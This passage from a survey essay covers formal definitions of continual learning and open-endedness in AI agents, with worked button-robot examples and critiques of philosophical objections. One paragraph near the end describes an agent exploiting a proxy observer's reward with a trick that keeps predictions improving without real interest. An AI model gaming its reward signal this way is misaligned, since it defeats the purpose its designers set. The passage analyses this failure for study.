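Meulemans and colleagues see their agents as an idealised model of current AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict actions and percepts together. Several of these current agents may well be copies of one model, so similarity between agents matters in practice. But the convergence theorems assume exact Bayesian updating and a grain of truth, and training a network doesn't guarantee either.

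## Can these frameworks describe learning that never ends?

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning and universal AI concern where learning ends up. An agent gets within some margin of the best policy and stays there. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues object to this picture of learning, and also to how little the theory tells us about the agent. (Their third dogma is the reward hypothesis.)

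### A missing agent and a final answer

Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process (MDP) and its variants, but Abel and colleagues argue that there is no comparable model of an agent. Q-learning is one particular learning algorithm, just as chess is one particular environment, so it isn't a general model. The usual definition of an agent as a policy is general enough, but it leaves out the agent's memory, its computing time and everything else about how it works. Abel and colleagues think this is why the field struggles even to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents.

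Abel and colleagues also object that researchers treat learning as a search for a solution. A program that learns Go, for example, can stop learning once it can't improve. This view comes naturally with the MDP, which always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state. Abel and colleagues want researchers to study learning as adaptation too, but they leave open how to measure progress when there is no solution to approach. Hamidi and Deacon complain that Abel and colleagues never define adaptation. Their own account combines the pursuit of a fixed objective with an evolutionary search for novelty, but it is conceptual and reports no experiments.

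The difference between solving and adapting already shows up when an agent estimates a single quantity from repeated observations. After each observation x, it moves its estimate m part of the way towards x:

$$m \leftarrow m + \alpha\,(x - m)$$

If the step size α is 1/n at the nth observation, the estimate m is the average of all observations so far. Suppose the quantity is 0 for 1,000 observations and then jumps to 1. Ten steps later, the average is 10/1,010, so its error is about 0.99. With α fixed at 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so after ten steps the error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The error halves within seven steps with the fixed step size, compared with 1,000 steps for the average.

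An estimate that keeps adapting is less accurate when nothing changes. If the quantity is constant and each observation has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average of 1,000 observations is typically off by about 0.03. The estimate with the fixed step size is typically off by about 0.23, however long it runs. The right step size therefore depends on how fast the world changes. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) analyse a quantity that drifts at random and find that the best step size shrinks as the drift slows. In their example, the best step size doesn't depend on how much information the agent can retain.

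### Learning as a search that never stops

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* makes the contrast exact. The designer first picks a set of behaviours, called a basis. For the robot with two buttons, the basis might contain "always grey" and "always red". A learning rule then selects one member of the basis after each history, and the robot does what that member would do at that moment. The robot stops searching if there is some possible history after which it acts like one member for ever. In symbols, an agent λ sometimes reaches the basis B if

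$$\exists h\;\exists b\in B\;\forall h':\quad \lambda(hh') = b(hh')$$

where h is a history that can occur and h′ is any possible continuation of it. A continual learning agent is one that never reaches the basis. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all of the best agents are continual learning agents.

Suppose a robot presses one of two buttons at each step. One button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and before each press there is a 1% chance that they swap roles. Always pressing the same button earns an average of 0.5 per step. A robot that repeats any press that was rewarded, and switches buttons after any press that wasn't, earns 0.99, the highest possible average. No optimal robot ever settles on one button, so this is continual reinforcement learning relative to a basis of the two robots that always press the same button.

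The paper includes an experiment with a larger problem of this kind. The environment switched between ten MDPs with different walls and rewards, with probability 0.001 at each step and without any signal to the agent. Two Q-learning agents both acted at random 15% of the time and differed only in their step size, which one kept at 0.1 and the other reduced towards zero. Averaged over 250 runs, the agent with the fixed step size earned more. This is unsurprising, because whatever the other agent settles on goes out of date at the next switch.

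The definition specifies what it means for a problem to require endless learning, which is different from having an environment that changes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier survey, classified problems by how much of the environment changes and what drives the change. But if the grey button's reward drops from 1 to 0.9 while the red button still gives no reward, the environment has changed and the robot can still stop learning. The newer definition needs no special notion of change, because an environment that responds to the whole history can already behave differently at different times.

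Whether learning counts as continual depends on the basis, however. Suppose the designer adds the rule "repeat a press that earned a reward, otherwise change buttons" to the basis. The best robot now follows this one policy from its first step, so it never has to search, and the problem with the swapping buttons no longer counts as continual. Now suppose the grey button always gives a reward, and the basis contains only "grey on odd steps, red on even steps" and its reverse. A robot that always presses grey has to switch between these two policies at every step, so it counts as a continual learner although its behaviour never changes. The paper proves that for any agent, infinitely many bases make it appear to keep searching.

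The paper replies that any definition of learning or convergence probably needs some arbitrary point of reference, and that practical limits constrain the choice. An engineer chooses a neural network that the available computers can run. Each setting of its weights is a member of the basis, and gradient descent is the learning rule. This is a good defence of the definition as a tool for engineers, but it also means that whether learning ever ends depends on the basis as well as the problem. For example, a chatbot with frozen weights that picks up a user's preferences during a conversation has stopped learning relative to a basis of weight settings, but not relative to a basis of fixed styles of reply.

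### When has a bounded agent converged?

*On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) builds limits into its model of an agent. A bounded agent has a finite set of internal states, a starting state, a rule that updates the state after each action and observation, and a policy that depends only on the internal state. The state includes everything about the agent, such as its memory, its weights and the settings of its learning algorithm. Any agent that runs on a real computer fits this description, as long as it doesn't update its state at random. The model partly supplies the missing standard model of an agent, but it doesn't specify what a good update rule looks like.

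Abel and colleagues define convergence in two ways. Convergence in behaviour depends on the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce everything the agent might do from now on. A robot that tries both buttons once and then commits to the better one needs several states at first, but only one after it commits. The number never rises and can't fall below one, so it eventually settles for every bounded agent. The robot that follows whichever button gives the reward always needs two states, one for each button. By this measure its behaviour has converged from the start, although it is a continual learner relative to the two fixed buttons.

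Convergence in performance depends on how much the agent's expected discounted reward can differ between two visits to the same internal state. A robot that always presses grey while the buttons keep swapping has only one internal state. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected discounted reward is about 9.15 just after grey has given a reward and about 0.85 just after grey has given none. The gap of 8.3 never closes, even though the robot's behaviour never changes. For the robot that follows the rewarding button, the gap is zero because its internal state records which button is rewarding. Abel and colleagues prove that in general either behaviour or performance can converge first. An agent may keep changing what it does after its learning curve has flattened. It may also stop changing and still do better at some times than at others, for reasons its memory doesn't record.

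### A world bigger than the agent

An agent's limits could be a reason for it to keep learning. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) holds that the world is so much larger than any agent that the agent can't store the best fixed solution, and should instead keep adjusting an approximate one to suit its current surroundings. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) raises the related problem that designers can't foresee how an agent's design will need to change. A long-lived agent may also gain access to cheaper computing, which a fixed design might not use well.

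Kumar and colleagues give an example in which the world's underlying rules never change. An agent predicts the price of electricity, which follows a different pattern in each of two seasons. An agent with a large enough network learns both patterns and then has nothing more to learn, but one that can store only one pattern has to relearn the other every time the season changes.

Suppose the price alternates between 1 for a 100-day summer and 0 for a 100-day winter. A forecaster that knows the season and can store two numbers eventually makes no errors, and can then stop updating. A forecaster that can store only one number and never changes it does best with 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every day. If it instead updates that number with a step size of 0.1, its average squared error falls to about 0.05. A larger step size would do better still, because these prices have no noise.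 The forecaster with one number should therefore never stop updating.

Kumar and colleagues therefore define continual learning as maximising the long-run average reward under a limit on computation per step. They point out that forgetting is not always a fault under this definition. Researchers often test an agent on its old tasks and call a decline "catastrophic forgetting", but forgetting a task doesn't reduce the average reward if the task never comes back. Forgetting a task that does come back may reduce it only slightly if the agent relearns the task quickly, as a software engineer might relearn a programming language for a year-long project. One weakness of the objective is that it ignores any finite beginning, so an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that doesn't.

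### An agent that its environment simulates

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, consider designer-imposed limits on computation ad hoc, so they derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their environment can run any program, and each of its cells changes according to the same local rule, as in the Game of Life. The agent is an automaton that occupies a finite patch of cells, and the environment's dynamics carry out all the agent's computation. They prove that if the patch interacts with its surroundings only through defined inputs and outputs, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. A larger patch gives the agent more capacity, but the world around it is still larger. AIXI also faces environments that can run any program, and it escapes this limit only because it is uncomputable.

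Being small doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to learn. If its goal were to stay still, a stone would do. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore add a goal that they call interactivity. If K is the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, interactivity is

$$I = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future}\mid\text{past})$$

where "past" and "future" are the agent's inputs and outputs before and after the present moment. An agent that always presses grey scores almost nothing, because its future is simple. An agent that presses buttons at random also scores almost nothing, because its past doesn't help to predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from what came before. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest achievable score grows with the agent's capacity, and propose that interactivity measures the ability to keep adapting.

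The exact definition doesn't quite describe learning that never ends. Suppose a robot has memorised a random string of 1,000 bits and recites it over and over. Describing its next 1,000 actions takes about 1,000 bits without knowing its past, but hardly any if its past is known, so the robot scores nearly as high as its memory allows even though it adapts to nothing. The proof that an agent must keep learning has a similar weakness, because it treats an automaton as having stopped learning only when its internal state stops changing. By that standard the robot is still learning, since its state changes as it keeps track of its place in the string.

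Because K is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues also define a practical version that uses prediction errors. The agent plans a sequence of actions and compares two copies of its own predictor. One copy stays frozen and the other learns as the sequence unfolds. The score is

$$\hat I = \sum_k \big(\delta_{\text{frozen},k}^2 - \delta_{\text{learning},k}^2\big)$$

where δ is the error at each step. Suppose, for simplicity, that the predictor guesses only the next action. If the agent has output 0 for a long time and now outputs 1 ten times, the frozen copy is wrong by 1 each time, for a total squared error of 10. A copy that learns with a step size of 0.1 has a total of about 4.6, so the score is 5.4. If the agent goes on outputting 1, its predictor soon expects that and the score falls to 0. Reciting a fixed loop stops paying too, once the predictor has learned it.

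Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent pursuing this goal is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning. Part of the second result is true by construction, since the two copies are identical if the predictor never changes. The theorem shows that some goals require agents of any size to keep learning forever, but not that a robot with an ordinary goal, such as cleaning floors, must keep learning because its world is big. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any reward-maximising behaviour that needs no more than that level.

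They tested the practical version on agents that observed only their own actions, each of which was a list of 1,000 numbers. A linear predictor estimated the discounted sum of future actions. At every step, the agent simulated its next ten actions, adjusted its policy to raise the score, acted once and updated the predictor. When the policy was a deep network with only linear layers, the agent kept its score up by producing slowly shifting waves, which the predictor could follow only by continuing to learn. When the network also used ReLUs, standard nonlinear units that replace negative numbers with zero, the agent's score collapsed and its actions showed no predictable structure. Adding layers to the linear network, up to four, raised the score considerably, but widening them helped only slightly.

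The comparison is suggestive, but Lewandowski and colleagues warn that their training method may explain part of the result. Calculating how to adjust a four-layer policy over ten simulated steps is like training a 40-layer network, which can be unstable. The test also has no external environment, so it measures whether a learning algorithm can keep up with changes it causes itself. This makes it useful for testing the algorithm, but weaker evidence about learning in a big world.

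### Is this a gap in expressiveness?

A defender of the older frameworks can reply that they already cover all this, because a changing world is a world with one more variable. If the hidden state includes which button currently gives reward, the flat with the swapping buttons is an ordinary POMDP with a fixed optimal policy. AIXI's class of environments contains every computable rule by which a world could change. AIXI is a single fixed function from histories to actions, and only its beliefs change as evidence comes in. On this view, small agents need endless adaptation because they lack the compute for the full solution, and the frameworks can express everything they should.

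These frameworks do seem able to express learning that never ends. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* uses the same history-based environments as universal AI because they are so general. There is also still a fixed solution, in the choice of agent. Suppose the robot's only percept is whether its last press earned a reward. There are 128 ways to build a deterministic robot with two internal states, counting every choice of starting state, update rule and policy. At least one of them must be best, and a designer who finds it can stop looking. The formal definition of continual reinforcement learning relies on this, because it is stated in terms of what the best agents do.

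Bowling and Elelimy would go further and give up optimal policies as the standard. They consider this standard one of four foundations of reinforcement learning that are hostile to continual learning. The other three are MDPs, the expected sum of rewards, and test environments that divide experience into separate episodes. They argue that the four support one another, so it is hard to replace them one at a time. But their objection to the standard of success doesn't prove that the framework can't describe continual learning.

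Unbounded agents can also need to keep adapting, so the other half of the reply, that only bounded agents do, is too simple. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent that repeatedly chooses one of two coins to toss. At every step, each coin may be replaced by a new one with an unknown bias. If heads gives a reward of 1, even an agent with unlimited memory and computing power has to keep learning about new coins. It never has to decide what to forget, because it can keep its whole history and recalculate its beliefs from scratch after every toss. A bounded agent has to choose what to keep, and in the example of the two seasons this is its only reason to go on learning.

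AIXI offers little help with this choice. Enlarging the state to cover every change doesn't help an agent that can't store the larger state. Strong asymptotic optimality is also the wrong standard. Kumar and colleagues point out that a limited agent's shortfall usually persists, whereas standard theory predicts that it will vanish. The forecaster with room for one number will never match the one with room for two, however good its learning rule is, so it makes more sense to compare it with the best forecaster of its own size. Orseau and Ring's formula defines the best agent of a given size, but it doesn't specify what that agent would remember.

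## Can open-endedness be defined mathematically?

Evolution, science and technology keep producing new things, and the later ones often build on the earlier ones. By contrast, a robot that keeps changing buttons to follow a moving reward never stops adapting but never does anything new. Researchers in artificial life, who simulate organisms on computers, wanted to know why most of their simulated evolution settled into a stable state or a repeating cycle. They called the missing property open-endedness. Their definitions mostly involve endless novelty or endless complexity, but according to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), the field has no agreed way to measure open-endedness.

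### Where new problems come from

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that an agent can't keep becoming more general if its data comes from a fixed source. Suppose a robot trains in a simulator that can generate a million different flats. Once the robot has mastered them all, it has nothing left to learn there. A fixed dataset has the same limit. The usual methods of exploration don't remove this limit, because they change only how soon and how often the agent sees what the source already contains.

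Collecting new data during use may not help either. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a virtual assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it goes there more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages and gets better at using them. Eventually it visits no other shop. Its parameters θ* have then reached a fixed point:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta^*)}\big[L(Z,\theta)\big]$$

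D(θ*) is the data the assistant generates when its parameters are θ*, and L is its error on that data. These parameters already minimize that error, so retraining on the same data leaves them unchanged, even if another shop is cheaper.

Jiang and colleagues therefore want training to include a search for new problems. The search covers every program m that defines an MDP, and looks for the one that maximises

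$$C(m,\pi) + \alpha\sum_i \Delta_D(m,m_i) - \sum_k \beta_k\,\Delta_G(m,\bar m_k)$$

C measures how much an agent with policy π could learn from m. It is low for a flat the robot has mastered and for one whose door needs a 50-digit code. The second term favours problems that differ from those already found. The third keeps the search close to seed problems that people chose, because most programs are malformed or pointless. Jiang and colleagues don't offer a specific method for this search.

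As they note, one could number all MDPs and combine them into one universal MDP whose state includes the number, so their argument doesn't reveal a gap in expressiveness. But this re-encoding doesn't help decide which problem the agent should practise next. "Fixed" also seems too broad a description of the difficulty. By the big world hypothesis, a small agent could keep learning from the one real world forever, so a learner exhausts a fixed source only if the source is small compared with the learner.

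### Novel and still learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that covers evolution and science as well as AI. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, papers or policies. An observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is novel if

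$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended for an observer if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. Novelty means that for any future artifact, there is a still later one that the observer would find harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more artifacts always makes any given later one easier to predict. They compare the observer to a research student who follows another lab's papers. The papers become more and more surprising, but reading the earlier ones helps the student predict the later ones.

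Their main AI example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at Go partly by playing against itself. The artifacts are the successive policies it produces in training. Expert players find the later policies surprising and can improve their own results by studying the earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues judged in 2024 that the language models of the time were not open-ended, because an observer who could model their fixed training data would eventually stop being surprised. They acknowledged that retraining a model or adding new material to its context weakens this argument. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), which builds on their definition, places many current systems on a continuum from static models to fully open-ended agents.

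### New goals for ever

An earlier definition asks for less. For Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, a process that produces tokens of any kind is open-ended to an observer if

$$\forall t\ \exists t'>t:\quad \text{the process produces a token at } t' \text{ that is new to the observer}$$

An open-ended process must produce infinitely many different tokens, since another new one always comes eventually. Sigaud and colleagues apply this idea to agents that are given goals or set their own. The reward depends on the current goal g as well as the history, and the problem is open-ended if an open-ended process generates the goals.

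Sigaud and colleagues admit that trivial cases qualify as open-ended, such as asking an agent to count to ever larger numbers or to travel at speeds ever closer to its maximum. One remedy is a more demanding observer. Another is to require new kinds of goal as well as new goals, so an agent that has been counting might next have to sort or build things. They concede that new kinds of goal can be trivial too.

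They also claim that an agent needs to keep learning to do well on an open-ended sequence of goals, but the counting example shows that this isn't always true. If the goals are "press grey once", "press grey twice" and so on, one short program achieves them all, and the robot has nothing more to learn once it runs it. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. They say the main limitation of their definition is that it doesn't imply that the agent makes any progress.

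### Counting useful information

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, make progress part of the definition. They object that an agent could produce novel and learnable policies for ever without getting better at anything. Their definition covers only bandits, environments in which the agent chooses an action and gets a reward, and its choice doesn't affect what it can do next. Let θ stand for the unknown facts about the environment and r̄ for the average reward of an action. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about θ that an agent needs to earn it:

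$$B_\rho=\inf_{A\,:\,\mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\,\ge\,\rho} I(\theta;A)$$

Here I(θ; A) is the mutual information between the facts and the action. Suppose one of two buttons, with equal probability, gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing. Pressing at random averages 0.5 and requires no information. Getting 1 every time requires one bit. Averaging 0.75 requires about 0.19 bits, the amount of information in a tip that is right three times in four.

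An environment is open-ended if, for some agent, the bit-equivalent of its expected rewards, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy prove that most standard bandits are not open-ended. In some, the agent gains information too slowly, because when rewards depend on a fixed number of unknown quantities and contain Gaussian noise, the total information an agent can gather grows only with the logarithm of time.

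In other environments, plenty of information arrives but most of it is useless. Suppose the robot has ten buttons, each of which pays an exact unknown amount between 0 and 1. A single press reveals a number with infinitely many digits, which is an infinite amount of information, but identifying the best button never takes more than log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Even infinitely many buttons aren't enough for open-endedness if their average payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. After a million steps the robot has tried at most a million buttons, and identifying the best of those takes only about 20 bits.

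Zhu and Van Roy then construct a bandit that passes. It has infinitely many switches, and at each step the robot may turn on any finite number of them. Each switch adds a hidden amount to the reward. These amounts average −1, and only about one in six is positive. If the robot knew the first m amounts, it would turn on only the switches with positive amounts and earn about 0.083m on average. They prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.89 bits, so an expected reward of 100 requires at least 289.

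Ordinary Thompson sampling fails here because it draws guesses for all the hidden amounts at once and so tries to turn on infinitely many switches. Restricting it to a large fixed set makes it well defined but not sensible, because every untested switch in the set lowers its reward by about 0.16 on average at first. With a fixed set of M switches, the bit-equivalent also can't exceed M bits. Zhu and Van Roy instead let the set grow. Training proceeds in periods that double in length, and in each one the robot considers a number of switches proportional to the period's length. Its total reward then grows with the square of time, which is enough for open-ended learning. No agent can make the average bit-equivalent grow faster than linearly with time.

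The reward needn't grow without limit. Zhu and Van Roy prove, for the case without noise, that a variant in which the total from the switches sets a success rate between 0 and 1 is also open-ended. Their lower bound on the information required rises from about 11 bits at a success rate of 0.99 to about 25 bits at 0.9999. But an agent that stopped at 0.9999 would fail only once in 10,000 steps, so it would gain little by improving further.

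Unlike the other two, this definition rules out learning that makes no difference, but it still leaves out something people usually mean by open-endedness. The hidden amounts are independent, so what the robot learns about one switch doesn't help with the next, and the robot never meets a new kind of problem.

### Noise, a counter and self-play

Simple cases show how far apart the three definitions are:

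| | Hughes and colleagues | Sigaud and colleagues | Zhu and Van Roy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single coin tosses | No | No | No |
| Ever longer strings of tosses | Yes, if the observer is still learning the coin's bias | Yes | No |
| Counter | Depends on the observer | Yes | No |
| Self-play in a finite game | For a time, to a human expert | No, if the tokens are deterministic policies | No |

Hughes and colleagues say that a television showing random noise stops being novel once the observer has learned the noise's distribution. But under their formula it was never novel, because an observer who makes the same prediction for every future screen has the same expected error on all of them. If someone keeps switching the television to a random new channel, the screens may be surprising, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

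But noise can pass their test if each artifact is longer than the last. Suppose artifact T is a string of T tosses of a bent coin, and the observer doesn't know the bias. With the usual logarithmic measure of error, longer strings are harder to predict, so the system is novel. Every string also improves the observer's estimate of the bias, so the system is learnable. Hughes and colleagues suggest subtracting the unavoidable part of the error, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a small mistake about the bias adds more error in a longer string. For Zhu and Van Roy, the strings contain almost nothing useful. A robot rewarded for guessing tosses needs to know only which side the coin favors, which is one bit.

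The counter prints 1, 2, 3 and so on. An observer who knows the rule makes no errors, so for that observer the counter is neither novel nor learnable. Another observer always expects the latest number to repeat. After seeing t numbers, this observer's error on the Tth is T − t. The error rises with T, which makes the counter novel, and falls with t, which makes it learnable, so the counter is open-ended to this observer. Passing the test for some observer is therefore a weak result. *ROTATE* (2025), which trains agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, includes an argument that its training procedure meets Hughes and colleagues' definition, but how much this means depends on the observer. The counter is easy to classify under Zhu and Van Roy's definition. If the robot earns a reward of n for naming the number n, its reward can be arbitrarily large, but the bit-equivalent is always zero.

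The definitions disagree most about self-play. A finite game has finitely many deterministic policies, so a program that plays it must eventually run out of new ones, though it may still surprise an expert for a lifetime. For Zhu and Van Roy, even perfect play has a bit-equivalent of zero if the robot knows the rules and plays against itself, because there are no unknown facts. AlphaGo made its discoveries by working out the consequences of rules it already had. A measure of information about the environment can't capture such discoveries, although they are among the clearest examples of a machine finding something new.

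### Whose surprise counts?

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who observes it. The same aircraft designs might baffle a mouse, teach an engineering student something and bore an alien with far greater knowledge, so only the student would find them open-ended. Hughes and colleagues accept this dependence, and point out that the question becomes objective once the observer is fixed. They require the observer's measure of error to be chosen without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts and judge ones it had invented.

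They also wonder whether all reasonable observers would agree. Such observers might agree if they predict roughly as Solomonoff's method does, but they would then find hardly any program open-ended. As a deterministic program runs without outside input, the probability that Solomonoff's method assigns to all of its remaining output tends to one. Later output therefore can't surprise such an observer much, even if the program is a self-play system with a fixed sequence of pseudorandom numbers.

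Open-endedness in a computer depends largely on the observer's limits. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines a measure of how much structure an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. The same data can look random to one observer and structured to another. The output of a good encryption program, for example, looks random to anyone who can't break the code. Such a measure could also register AlphaGo's discoveries, because a player with limited computing power can learn a great deal from games that follow from known rules.

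Limited memory can make learnability fail. Hughes and colleagues describe someone who reads increasingly hard Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, the reader starts to forget earlier ones, and an article on the chain rule gets harder for someone who has forgotten what a derivative is. An average Go player may also stop learning from a superhuman program long before an expert does.

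Tests of open-endedness are also limited by how long a system can be observed. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if it meets their conditions up to some horizon. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, stayed novel for about a month. Sigaud and colleagues require an infinite horizon, which nobody can observe, so they suggest plotting how many new goals an agent has found and extrapolating. But a process that stops after its thousandth new goal looks the same as an endless one until then.

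In *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016) define open-ended evolution by the growth of complexity, without reference to an observer. They prove that a computable system can be open-ended in their strong sense only if it is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer certain questions about its behaviour. Their definition doesn't depend on who is observing the system, but it makes open-endedness much harder to check.

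### A reward for learnable novelty

Zhu and Van Roy's definition belongs to the reward framework because the agent's goal is still reward. It classifies environments by how much an agent must learn to earn more reward. Sigaud and colleagues' goals mostly fit too, because a goal that arrives in a percept is part of the history, and a reward may depend on the history. However, they also allow new observations and actions, which AIXI doesn't permit because its sets of both are fixed. A robot that later acquires an arm can use it only if the original actions include some way of sending the arm commands.

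Their requirement of endless novelty is harder to turn into a reward. If an observer labels each token as new or old, temporal logic can state the requirement as GF new, but discounted reward can't express it. Suppose Alice gives the robot 1 for every new token, with a discount factor of 0.9. A robot that produces a new token at each of its first fifty steps and then stops gets 9.95, while one that produces a new token every ten steps forever gets about 1.5. A long-run average ranks these two robots correctly, but it fails when new tokens become steadily rarer. If they appear at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the process never ends, but its average is zero, the same as if it had stopped.

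Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition goes further beyond reward, because it compares expected errors. Suppose that, for some observer, one system's expected errors rise towards 1 at even steps and fall towards 0 at odd steps, while another's do the reverse, and the two always add up to 1. Each system is novel, but if a coin flip decides which one runs, the expected error is always one half and the combination isn't novel. No method that scores individual histories and takes the expected score can reproduce this, for the same reason that none could express Alice's limit on expected scratches. It is hard to see why anyone would want a goal with this feature, so little seems lost by dropping it.

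The natural substitute is a reward for learning itself. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offered a principle of this kind as an explanation of curiosity, creativity and much else. One version compares the observer's latest prediction of an artifact with the prediction it would have made k steps earlier:

$$r_T = \ell(T-k,\,T) - \ell(T-1,\,T)$$

This is a Markov reward if the state includes the observer's memory. Like Lewandowski and colleagues' practical measure of interactivity, it is zero for a pattern the observer has already mastered. It also averages zero for familiar noise.

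But the observer's feedback now helps train the system it judges, so Hughes and colleagues call it a proxy observer. The agent will look for whatever keeps the proxy's predictions improving, even if a person would not find it interesting. With k = 10, the observer that always predicts the latest number will repeat gives the counter a reward of 9 at every step. A better proxy would recognize the counter's pattern, but a capable agent might find a subtler trick that works just as well. Jiang and colleagues' seed problems help keep the search relevant, but people have to continue choosing and revising them.

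*Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that no amount of optimisation within a fixed language of ideas can produce an open-ended mind, which must also be able to construct new languages. Its proof assumes an endless source of novelty. The paper notes that no finite machine can be such a source, so either the assumption fails for real machines or the novelty has to come from outside them.

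## Is some part of intelligence beyond any such framework?

All the frameworks so far fix something before the agent starts, such as its actions and percepts, its hypotheses or its goal. If a fixed language of ideas limits a mind, they may all have that limit. Some philosophers and biologists argue that no extension of the frameworks could remove it. Their three main arguments concern where goals come from, how many uses an object has, and how an agent decides what is relevant.

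### Where goals and boundaries come from

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, as the ability to achieve goals, covers only part of it. In outline, they argue:

1. The definition assumes an agent that already has a goal and a clear boundary with its environment.
2. Real agents acquire both gradually, through the same process that forms them.
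3. That process is itself a kind of intelligence, because an agent must find a problem before it can solve one.
4. So a definition that takes goals and boundaries for granted leaves out part of intelligence.

A formal framework can omit the boundary between agent and environment, as Orseau and Ring's embedded version does. But the designer still supplies the utility function, and the formula doesn't explain how such a boundary forms.

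Goals are harder to cover than environments. Weinbaum and Veitas consider a "universal goal" that would cover all goals, as the universal mixture covers all environments. They call the idea absurd because whatever serves some goals will harm others. Suppose a robot's goal is equally likely to be pressing grey or pressing red. If the robot never finds out which, every policy succeeds half the time on average. But in the standard loop, the robot sees its rewards. If it presses grey once and then switches to red unless that press was rewarded, it wastes at most one press under either goal. An agent can therefore be general across goals if its percepts contain evidence about which one applies. This answers their objection, but something outside the agent still has to determine the reward.

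Another reply is that a longer history or a higher-order goal can describe any change of goals. Suppose the robot collects pebbles for a year and then takes up painting. A history-dependent reward function can reward collecting pebbles in the first year and painting in the second. But this is an empty re-encoding of the robot's behavior, because someone could write that function only after watching the robot, and a reward for staying put would fit a stone equally well.

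A higher-order goal can do better if it predicts the next change. "Do whatever you can still learn most from" implies that the robot will give up pebbles once it can learn nothing more from them. If it keeps collecting them after that, the description is wrong. Schmidhuber and others proposed rewards for learning of this kind, which explain some changes of goal but not where the wish to learn came from.

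Weinbaum and Veitas also say the definition excludes environments where other agents' goals emerge during the interaction. This seems mistaken, because a history-based environment can contain agents whose behaviour depends on everything that has happened. Reflective oracles extend this to agents as capable as the learner.

Their own proposal, which draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, asks how agents and objects arise rather than assuming either. They concede that nobody can ever speak of this idea clearly. They are right that Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't explain how agents come to exist, but a measure doesn't have to do that, just as a stopwatch can time runners without explaining how they are able to run. The omission matters more if we want to know what a system would pursue without being given a goal.

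### Uses that nobody can list

The psychologist James Gibson called the things an environment offers an animal "affordances". A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, build an argument against artificial general intelligence on this idea:

1. General intelligence includes finding new uses for things.
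2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. A program can only draw conclusions from the categories its designers gave it, explicitly or implicitly.
4. So a program can't find truly new uses, and no program can have general intelligence.

Roli and colleagues' main example is an engine block. It can drive a car, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on one of its corners. You can't infer that it cracks coconuts from the fact that it holds down papers. They compare a program's world to a box of Lego bricks, which allows a huge but fixed range of combinations, and the real world to the same box with sticky tape and a cutter added.

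The simplest reply is that a finite alphabet can encode any percept or action. Suppose the robot's arm has six joints, and the robot sends each joint one of ten commands, ten times a second. In 30 seconds it can send 10¹⁸⁰⁰ different sequences of commands. This finite set includes every way the arm could use the block, the tape or the cutter in that time, even uses nobody has named, though the uses themselves may be impossible to list. This answers the claim that no fixed space of possibilities suffices, at least for a robot with a fixed body and fixed senses, but it doesn't explain how the robot would find the right movements.

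A universal class of hypotheses also lets the agent form categories that nobody supplied. Suppose the robot has tried 20 objects on 10 kinds of nut and recorded all 200 results. A program that simply lists the results needs about 200 bits. Another program gives each object one bit and each kind of nut one bit, and predicts a crack when both bits are 1. If the rule takes 50 bits, this program has 80 bits in all, so it starts with about 2¹²⁰ times the weight of the list. The bit for each object amounts to "has a hard edge". With this program, one trial of a new kind of nut on a hard-edged object predicts the results for all the other objects.

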